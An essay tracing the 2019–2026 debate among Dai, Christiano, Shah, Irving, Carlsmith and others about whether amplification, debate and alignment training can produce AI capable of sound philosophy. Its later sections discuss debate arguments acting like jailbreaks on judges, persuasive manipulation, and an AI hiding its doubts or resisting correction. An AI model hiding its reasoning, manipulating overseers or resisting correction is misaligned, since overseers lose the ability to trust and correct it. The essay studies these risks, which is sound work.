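Dai pointed out that Christiano's essay on corrigibility described only one human. The basin of attraction seemed to require that the same person train the AI, be the one it defers to, and be the source of its preferences. Christiano said he usually pictured the overseer as something like a Google engineer and the user as a visitor to Google's website. The overseer trains a system to answer questions, including what an agent should do to be corrigible to Alice, the current customer. The agent would be imperfectly corrigible to Alice because the engineers' motives are imperfect, much as with other technologies. Dai replied that this changed the meaning of "corrigible", since Google won't let Alice modify its AI and won't tell her how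 to hack into a bank.

The distinction answers one version of the objection. If Alice is convinced that only language users matter morally, her conviction is no longer built into every copy in the tree, because the copies are of someone else, whom the developers chose and trained. But the overseer must still judge what it would mean to help Alice with a moral question. An overseer who finds it obvious that insects don't matter morally won't think to tell Alice that the question is open, and neither will a corrigible system built from that overseer's judgments. What happens to Alice's values after that is mostly outside the problem Christiano was trying to solve. In HCH, the overseer and the user are different people only if someone outside the tree supplies the top question.

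### Philosophy as slow problem solving

Someone in each of these roles has to reason well about unfamiliar questions. Dai tried to describe this kind of reasoning in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* in February 2019, where he proposed that philosophy is what people do with questions for which they have no established method. A learning system given an unfamiliar input extrapolates more or less at random, but people can sometimes notice that the input is unfamiliar, feel confused, and begin to reason. As far as anyone knows, this reasoning works on every kind of problem, but it is very slow, and some questions have been open for thousands of years.

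One commenter thought ordinary statistics could reproduce the feeling of confusion. A program that has seen 1,000 heads in a row is nearly sure that the coin always lands heads. After one tail, it becomes less certain and should explore more. If it started by treating every bias of the coin as equally likely, that tail widens the spread of its estimate by about 40 per cent. This works because the program already counted tails as possible, whereas an overseer who has never considered that insects might matter has no such possibility to consider more likely.

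Dai also compared philosophy to a debate with no fixed number of rounds. A mathematician can usually settle a dispute by producing a proof. A claim that can be settled this way has the form ∃x R(x), meaning that some x passes a check R that anyone can run quickly. A claim that must also survive objections has the form ∃x ∀y R(x, y), meaning that some argument x holds up against every objection y. Allowing a rejoinder gives ∃x ∀y ∃z R(x, y, z), and each further reply moves the claim up a level in what computer scientists call the polynomial hierarchy. Dai suspected that no fixed level is high enough for philosophy. In December he had warned that several approaches to alignment would mostly speed up the kind of progress found at low levels, so that technology would advance faster than philosophy. A commenter replied that philosophers only have to find methods for solving problems, not solve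 the hardest ones themselves.

If each level of HCH handles one round of objection and reply, a ten-level tree handles ten. A flaw that appears only in the eleventh round goes unnoticed, and nothing in the answer indicates that it was missed. An infinite tree would not have this limit, but nobody can build one.

Dai's last comparison in the post is with a machine that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described. Unlike an ordinary program, which prints its answer and stops, this machine may revise its output and need never stop. It counts as solving a problem if, after finitely many revisions, its output is correct and never changes again. An observer may have no way to tell when the output has reached that point.

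Such a machine can determine whether any program will ever halt, which no ordinary program can do in every case. It writes "no" and starts running the program. If the program halts, the machine changes its output to "yes". The final output is always right, but nobody can be sure that a "no" is final. Dai thought philosophy was a lot like this, because a new argument can always overturn an old conclusion.

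In HCH, by contrast, each copy of the human has a deadline. A copy given 15 minutes to decide whether suffering is enough for moral weight reports whatever she believes when the time runs out. In IDA, distillation then trains the next model to give that answer immediately. She could mark the answer as provisional, as a careful overseer would, but she has to know which of her answers are provisional.

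### What imitation can copy

Dai divided philosophical reasoning into three activities. A person proposes ideas and arguments, evaluates them, and updates a hidden state of mind that changes how she will propose and evaluate in future. With hₜ for that state at time t, the model looks like this:

- Proposing: xₜ is drawn from P(x | hₜ), her own distribution over new ideas.
- Evaluating: she gives xₜ the score V(xₜ, hₜ).
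- Updating: hₜ₊₁ = U(hₜ, x₁, …, xₜ).

Evaluation looks the easiest of the three activities to imitate, because people constantly give verdicts on arguments. Original philosophical ideas are rare, so a model has few examples of proposing to learn from, and nobody can observe the hidden state. Engineers could train a model on the verdicts and then search for the arguments it scores highest. Dai thought this had some chance of working well, but he couldn't see how anyone could be confident, without a deeper understanding of metaphilosophy, that leaving out the other two activities wouldn't end in disaster. The search might also find arguments that exploit faults in the model of V.

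Dai did not mention IDA or HCH in the post, but the model applies to both, with different results. An HCH made of exact copies keeps all three functions, because each copy has the person's complete state, h₀, and her ways of proposing, evaluating and updating. But no copy has long to think, because every consultation starts again from h₀ and lasts 15 minutes. Any change in the copy's state during that time is lost, except for what she writes in her reply. She can pass on a new argument, but not a growing unease about her view of animals that she couldn't yet put into words.

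Distillation is harder, since the model has to infer the hidden state from behaviour. Two overseers might both say that harming dogs, pigs and chimpanzees is wrong, one believing it because these animals feel pain and the other because they resemble people. Their answers could match on every training question but differ on insects, or after ten more years of argument. A model trained on those answers could end up with either state, or with one that no human has ever had.

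IDA has a partial remedy. Christiano said in December that he normally had in mind a version in which training continues while the system is in use. The real overseer would then keep living and changing her mind, and the model would be updated to match. But her hidden state would still develop at human speed, while the work the system can do quickly would speed up.

Dai thought that if people can't reverse-engineer the process, they might at least protect it, either by stopping technological progress or by having AIs take their goals from simulated humans in a safe environment. One commenter suggested building increasingly good models of philosophy and checking them against each other and against human reasoning that the models had not seen. If the models kept agreeing as they improved, people could take actions that most of the models rated acceptable. Dai answered that all the models could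 fail on a whole class of philosophical problems that nobody had tested because nobody yet knew the class existed. He considered the plan much riskier than understanding philosophy properly, or than giving a group of excellent thinkers a safe place to work without time pressure. Forethought later proposed a series of evaluations similar to the commenter's.

Another commenter doubted that anyone could solve metaphilosophy before solving many ordinary philosophical problems, in areas such as decision theory and epistemology. The commenter argued that automating a task is usually harder than doing it, just as building a walking robot is harder than walking. In the commenter's most hopeful story, philosophers would solve many problems, notice which patterns of thought kept producing the solutions, and find reasons to trust those patterns on new problems. Dai thought a class of problems might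 be easier to understand than the individual problems in it, since an AI with a good decision theory could solve a complex decision problem that its designers barely understood. He also said that people already know how to "walk" in philosophy, only very slowly. But people could walk long before anyone built a walking robot, so this second point does little to weaken the analogy.

Dai did not expect a solution before advanced AI arrived. He thought trying to find one had a small chance of a large benefit, and that failure would at least provide some evidence of how hard the problem is, which might help persuade people to accept a sacrifice as large as halting technology.

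### Five routes and a corrigible helper

On the same day, Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, listed five ways in which AI might go well despite all this:

1. People solve the important philosophical problems in advance and program in the answers.
2. People come to understand philosophical reasoning as well as they understand mathematical reasoning, and program that into the AI.
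3. The AI learns philosophical reasoning from humans, or uses simulated humans to solve the problems.
4. Humanity halts technological progress after building AI but before colonising space, and thinks for thousands or millions of years.
5. AIs are corrigible to their users, enough users care about philosophy, and the AIs keep them safe until they find the answers.

HCH belongs to the third route, and a corrigible AI trained by IDA would mainly serve the fifth. Dai thought something was likely to go wrong on each. A reader called this an argument from lack of imagination. Dai replied that he had listed only the routes he and others could find, and that when every plausible approach looks hard, the problem probably is hard. Saunders asked whether a pretty good future, as opposed to the best possible one, required so much philosophy. Dai granted that there was a significant chance it didn't,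 but he didn't want to rely on luck.

Shah was most optimistic about the fifth route and planned to say so in his Alignment Newsletter. He argued that overseers who care about philosophy would worry about value drift, so a corrigible AI would take care to avoid it. The AI could hold back questions that might corrupt the overseers until they had worked out, with its help, what corruption is. He saw no reason they couldn't solve metaphilosophy the same way, since anything people could do about it now should be easier with a corrigible AI's help.

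Dai answered in the comments on *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty* that solving metaphilosophy is itself a philosophical problem. He argued that if people had made little progress on it by the time AI reached human level, AI probably wouldn't help much, especially compared with how much it would speed up technology. Shah thought this could mean either of two things. One was that metaphilosophy is too hard for AI, which he considered no reason to work on it now. The other was that AI couldn't help because people had failed to start early, and he saw no argument for that claim. He said that whether a corrigible AI can help with hard philosophy was definitely a crux for him.

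Shah then compared philosophy with science. He noted that real experiments are slow and yield little data, whereas the internet is full of philosophical writing, and he expected AI to have roughly the human mix of abilities. Dai replied that scientific papers are even more plentiful, and that experiments and simulations show when a scientific idea has failed. He argued that this check lets developers push machine learning hard in science without it going badly wrong, and that philosophy has no such check. He also expected companies to spend more on technical ability because more customers would pay for it. Shah thought that would only continue the present imbalance. He accepted the point about checks where machine learning works on a problem directly. Where it has to work through human reasoning, as in IDA, he took the point as a reason for pessimism about solving metaphilosophy, but not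 as proof that technology would get further ahead of philosophy.

Dai conceded that AI might become good at philosophy for the same mysterious reason that humans did. But he asked how anyone who didn't understand metaphilosophy would know whether such an AI was helping people or leading them astray. Shah agreed that this was a strong argument for Dai's position. He remained optimistic but had no good arguments for his optimism, and removed it from his newsletter.

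## 2020 to 2026: from amplification to AI that does philosophy

In 2021 Christiano described intent alignment as one step towards a larger goal, decoupling deliberation from competition. He used "deliberation" to mean working out what one wants, learning from other people and settling disagreements with them, and "competition" to mean activities such as making money, running political campaigns and fighting wars. People do both at once, and he feared that competition would speed up with AI and push them towards whatever beliefs and habits happen to win.

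His example has two rivals, Alice and Bob. They could agree to stop competing until they know what they want, but they would have to halt even ordinary economic growth if it might give one of them an advantage. With aligned AI, they could think for as long as they like while their AIs earn resources, fight for them and protect them, and only later say what the resources are for. This is close to the last of the five routes Dai listed in 2019, in which people do the philosophy slowly and the AIs mainly have to keep them safe.

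Christiano conceded that the separation breaks down when people talk to each other. Alice needs Bob's arguments to deliberate well, and Bob can use the same conversation to manipulate her. Christiano credited Dai with much of this point, did not think intent alignment solved the problem, and had no clean answer. He also worried about losing the pressure that competition puts on communities to reason well. Today, a community with bad habits of reasoning tends to lose ground to others, but if its AIs guarantee its share of resources, the rest of the world can only wait for it to "snap out of it".

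Dai thought this might be the normal case. In the comments he suggested that human deliberation may have progressed as far as it did only because of competition. The norms of the European Enlightenment spread largely by conquest, or because societies adopted them to avoid being conquered. Without such pressure, standards of reasoning might drift like fashions in clothing, since people hold beliefs partly to signal loyalty or status. He guessed that failures of deliberation would reduce the future's potential value by well over half. Christiano guessed a loss of 10 per cent from failures that the wisest living people would avoid, and a further 10 per cent from failures that are harder to avoid.

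Christiano saw little evidence that permanent backsliding would be widespread. Dai admitted that he had no direct evidence it would be permanent, but he pointed to recent American politics, including people close to him whom he couldn't talk out of believing that an election had been stolen. This shows that sensible people can get stuck for months, but it is little evidence about whether they would stay stuck for centuries.

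Still, Christiano had changed his estimate since 2018, when he guessed that work on how values change was about ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. He now rated the value lost to bad deliberation as comparable in importance to alignment, with 10 to 100 times less investment, and called this a strong initial case for doing more. He worried most that AI might let people permanently lock in a poor view, and he favoured restricting some kinds of binding commitment. Dai, in turn, conceded that if people learned to define manipulation and enforce agreements against it, they might not need to solve metaphilosophy in the technical sense, at least to prevent this particular loss. He thought almost nobody was working on either problem.

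Another commenter doubted that the AIs could keep their owners out of the competition. If the conflict is strange enough, Alice may not know what she intends, so her AI would have to ask her to deliberate while the competition is still going on.

### Skills that do not fit into text

In a December 2021 interview with Filan, Christiano put misalignment at perhaps half of the total risk in the early shift from human to machine thinking. Among the other risks, he was most concerned about those in which humanity survives but does something it might otherwise have regarded as a mistake, for instance because AI can produce better rhetoric than people have ever faced. He named Dai as someone who tries to stop others from forgetting such risks, though he still spent almost all his own time on intent alignment.

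He also described a limit on splitting up tasks, though he was not answering Dai. People can't find the height of the Eiffel Tower by splitting the question into ones they can answer by thought alone, because somebody has to go and look. Machine learning stores many such facts in a network. People could in principle read all the training data and draw their own conclusions, but the trained AI has only the results. It can't necessarily carry out the steps by which it learned them, so its copies in a tree can't either.

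Christiano was therefore considering a method called imitative generalisation, in which the training process searches for a reference manual to give to people. It revises the manual so that people who trust it make better predictions, and they then use it to answer questions they couldn't answer before. But a text manual would be inadequate, because some skills take an enormous amount of text to describe. For example, an image classifier may have learned to associate a certain curve with books. Dai had made much the same point in 2018 about what a translator knows. If a philosopher's sense that an argument has gone wrong is a skill of this kind, a written manual would leave most of it out.

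### Whether philosophical competence comes by default

Dai (2023), in *Meta Questions about Metaphilosophy*, asked why almost nobody else was working on metaphilosophy. He described the positions of four people he knew, without naming them, and thought the problem looked far from under control. The first expected the leading AI project to get far ahead, copy human minds into computers and leave philosophy to the copies. The second had an unpublished idea and thought the problem wouldn't be very hard. The third kept it at the back of their mind while doing other work. The fourth thought it was important and neglected but felt better suited to intent alignment.

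One commenter, who was building a company, gave a different reason for staying away: people are very bad at long chains of abstract reasoning without regular contact with reality. The commenter expected to learn more philosophy from running an institution than from thinking in isolation. Dai asked which philosophical questions anyone had ever cleared up that way. The commenter cited better practical decisions and a clearer idea of their own values, and compared the effort to physicists building particle accelerators. These answers don't settle a question like the moral standing of insects. If philosophy does need regular contact with reality, that is another reason to doubt philosophy done by a tree of people answering text messages.

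The commenter also suspected that there is no correct way to do philosophy. Another reader replied that this would make the work more urgent, because a smarter AI would have no right method to discover, and people would have to decide which method they endorse before they delegate.

In 2024 a different critic asked why ordinary training wouldn't be enough, since AIs would learn from the existing philosophical literature and people would correct them through direct feedback, debate or amplification. The critic expected people to notice if an AI was bad at philosophy and to refuse it power, just as nobody would employ an AI mathematician that couldn't do mathematics. If the worry was that people can't tell good philosophy from philosophy that merely looks good, the critic argued, the same problem arises in economic policy, so researchers should work on evaluation in general.

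Dai answered that the world can probably recover from a bad economic policy, but may not recover if people use new technology to lock in their present values permanently, perhaps to prove their loyalty to a religion or ideology. He also expected developers to optimise AIs for persuasion, leaving people with no defence against bad but convincing arguments. He was unsure whether the default methods would fail, and said this uncertainty "leaves a lot of room for risk". He remarked that year that the AI laboratories were not using amplification or debate. Where that is true, the default is ordinary human feedback, which rewards whatever convinces the person giving it.

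### The objection applied to debate

In debate, two AIs argue for competing answers before a human judge, who can hopefully follow a dispute about a flaw she would never have found herself. Researchers have run debates between language models, with weaker models in place of the human judge, and found that debate did better than letting one AI argue its case alone.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, sets out what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. Debate should make honesty the winning strategy, provided that the models don't hold back during training, they can't win with arguments too complicated to check, and the human input is good. Some mistakes will remain, so the developer keeps retraining the system while it is in use.

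Suppose one decision can do at most ρ worth of damage and k steps pass before retraining. With a perfect training objective, the system's total shortfall after T steps relative to a fully aligned system is of order ρk√T. The average shortfall per step is then of order ρk/√T, so running the system a hundred times as long cuts the average to a tenth. The guarantee is useful only when ρk is small compared with everything at stake, and a decision that permanently changes what people value doesn't meet that condition.

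In 2025, debate was still largely a research programme. Buhl and colleagues, who advocate it, limited their sketch of a debate-based safety argument to AI research inside a company and excluded questions that involve value judgements, including ethical ones. They did not think anyone could yet make a strong safety argument this way.

In the comments, Dai again raised his concern about unfamiliar questions. A debater might ask the judge something she has never considered, and she would either give a confused answer or need a long time to think it through. An argument might also work on her the way a jailbreak works on a language model. This could happen while the debaters are still in training.

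Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, broadly agreed. He proposed looking for forms of debate that report uncertainty when new questions are too different from those people usually answer correctly. He also suggested that developers could formalise parts of a subject to rely less on human judgement, though he admitted that this "may be rough" in philosophy. Dai thought formalisation wouldn't work there, because formal proposals in decision theory had looked good at first and later turned out to be flawed, as had Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of learning from evidence that favours simple hypotheses.

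Irving replied that a flawed theory can still be safe to use if people know roughly where it fails. Physicists knew at what energies and distances they had tested Newton's laws, and they saw the laws begin to fail long before they had relativity. An overseer in their position can decline to answer questions outside the tested range, though she then forgoes any better theory her AI may know. Irving acknowledged that this works only if the handicap is tolerable, since a rival who uses the better theory might win.

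This adds a mechanism to Christiano's 2018 idea of "admit ignorance", and it is an improvement because the overseer no longer has to recognize on her own that a question is beyond her competence. But astronomers could measure where the predictions of Newton's laws were wrong, whereas Dai objected that nobody can formally mark out where a philosophical theory holds. He added that people accept wrong philosophical ideas and are then hard to talk out of them, citing the long split between analytic and continental philosophy. Irving thought Dai's worry was less likely to matter than Dai did, but he did not put the probability very low.

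### Carlsmith and the next few steps

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, addressed the question in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (January 2026). His starting point is similar to Dai's. People learn a concept from familiar cases, and philosophy is how they decide what the concept implies in unfamiliar ones. Carlsmith argues that AIs will have to extend human concepts constantly, so safety depends partly on how they do it.

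He doubts that there is always a correct way to do philosophy. Someone asking whether it is acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments has to extend moral practices that were never designed for the question, and different extensions may be equally consistent. People may still want an AI to extend these practices as they would, even if they can't describe how they do it. He therefore writes of "human-like" rather than correct philosophy. On this view, teaching an AI philosophy is more like raising a child in a culture than like teaching an AI mathematics, and copying people is less of a compromise than it was for Dai.

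Carlsmith rejects the idea that people must solve metaphilosophy first. He grants that a good future probably requires the right answers about consciousness, moral standing and decision theory, but argues that people don't yet need those answers or the procedure that would produce them. They need to take the next few steps well, as they always have had to. An AI doesn't need subtle philosophy to classify killing everyone or lying about its motives as wrong, and it can often ask when it is unsure about something else. People also get philosophical questions wrong all the time and carry on, because a mistake is catastrophic only if it sets them permanently on the wrong path.

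This is a serious answer to Dai's demand for verification. He wanted grounds for confidence about everything a system might eventually conclude, a standard no human institution has ever met.

However, it depends heavily on being able to ask. In a separate discussion in 2026, Dai described an otherwise aligned superintelligence in a world that moves very fast by human standards. It has to decide which alliances to join, how to respond to threats and whether to grant a request that may go against its user's real values. The user may be bad at philosophy, and the AI may not be able to predict what he would say after thinking for a very long time. Slowing down would help if competitors allowed it.

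Carlsmith himself makes an exception for manipulation. He would first build AIs that don't turn on people, then use them to prepare for the more delicate philosophical questions, such as how to govern the settlement of space. But those first AIs will already be able to manipulate the people they work with, so they need a very human-like idea of what manipulation is, and they must extend it in ways people would endorse to cases people can't understand. The first of the next few steps therefore includes one of the hardest problems on Dai's list. Dai complained in 2018 that nobody knows how to tell manipulation from useful discussion.

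### Whether alignment training spoils philosophy

Carlsmith separates being able to do human-like philosophy from being disposed to do it. He expects the ability to arrive by default, since a superintelligence would know better than people do how they would extend a concept. He thinks the main difficulty is getting it to reason that way when it could reason differently. He considers this mostly a version of the wider problem of getting good work out of AIs on questions that experiments can't quickly settle. It may be a harder version, because events eventually confirm or refute a forecast but never an ethical conclusion.

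A month earlier, Dai had given a reason to expect trouble with disposition in particular. Philosophers haven't settled what values are, so a competent reasoner should be uncertain too, and some of the possible answers conflict with serving humans. If there are objective moral truths, an AI should perhaps follow those when its users don't. If an agent's real values are whatever it would endorse after full reflection, the AI may have real values of its own. An AI that takes these possibilities seriously can't be certain that it ought to be aligned with anyone.

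Training that rewards complete alignment might therefore teach the AI to avoid such thoughts. It might become dogmatically sure that there are no moral truths, or profess uncertainty in general but never apply it to itself. It might also hide its doubts. Dai saw the same conflict in corrigibility, because a philosophically competent AI would often have to accept correction from people it has good reason to think are wrong. He said the argument reduced his hope for AIs that are both aligned and philosophically competent, which had been his main hope apart from a lasting pause in AI development. He had only recently thought of the argument and was unsure how far to trust it.

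One commenter suggested dividing the work among systems that research philosophy without thinking of themselves as agents with a stake in the answer, systems that plan on behalf of people, and tools that follow instructions. This might avoid the conflict, though somebody would still have to judge what the philosophical systems produce. The argument also assumes that an AI's doubts about morality will change what it does, but plenty of people are unsure whether there are moral truths and keep their promises anyway. Dai assumed a design in which philosophical beliefs can affect behaviour, which he thought true of current systems, but this doesn't show that these particular doubts would affect it.

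### A ladder of judges

The writer Bentham's Bulldog made the most optimistic case of this period in *Can AI do philosophy?*, a guest essay for Forethought. He gave about a 60 per cent chance that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions, and thought AIs would probably get closer than humans even if they fell short. He argued that humans' ability to do philosophy was a by-product of evolution selecting for reproduction, while developers can aim for that ability directly. His impression was that current models already answer philosophical questions better than most undergraduates, though less well than doctoral students.

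His main proposal is to train AIs to do philosophy in stages. Human philosophers grade AIs on the quality of their reasoning, whether or not they agree with the conclusions, and developers train the AIs to do better. The improved AIs then grade the next generation. The scheme works if judges can recognise philosophy somewhat better than their own, as many people can see that Derek Parfit was a great philosopher without being able to write like him.

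Like amplification, the ladder depends on every step working. If each of ten rungs independently has a 95 per cent chance of improving real competence rather than the appearance of it, the chance that all ten do so is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. The essay suggests running several ladders and trusting the conclusions they converge on. That would catch independent errors, but the ladders all start from human philosophers and could inherit the same mistakes from them.

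The essay also presents a plan by the researcher Carl Shulman that relies less on human judges. Developers would train several superintelligences with different rules of reasoning, which might give great weight to intuitions, for example, or to simplicity. They would test the systems on questions with checkable answers, in areas such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the best performer the questions whose answers can't be checked. Bentham's Bulldog grants that good rules for one kind of question may be poor rules for the other, and that ethics may depend on starting with the right intuitions, so two systems could forecast equally well and still disagree about the ethics of how insects are treated.

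Dai had long expected AI to help with mathematics, where computers can check proofs, much sooner than with moral philosophy. In an interview for Forethought, he discussed whether the wisdom of leading AIs must lag behind their skill in coding, mathematics and science, and whether well-designed institutions could make philosophical agreement unnecessary.

The philosopher Timothy Williamson holds that philosophy differs from the sciences no more than they differ from one another, and in 2026 one writer used this view to argue that philosophy might keep pace with the sciences. Dai replied that mathematics has set theory and science has Solomonoff induction, though both are imperfect, and challenged the writer to produce anything comparable for philosophy. Another commenter thought that whether philosophy resembles a science mattered less than what feedback it gets. An AI that decides 2 + 2 =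 5 will soon run into trouble, the commenter argued, but one that adopts a terrible moral doctrine may face resistance only from people, and only while they still have the power to object.
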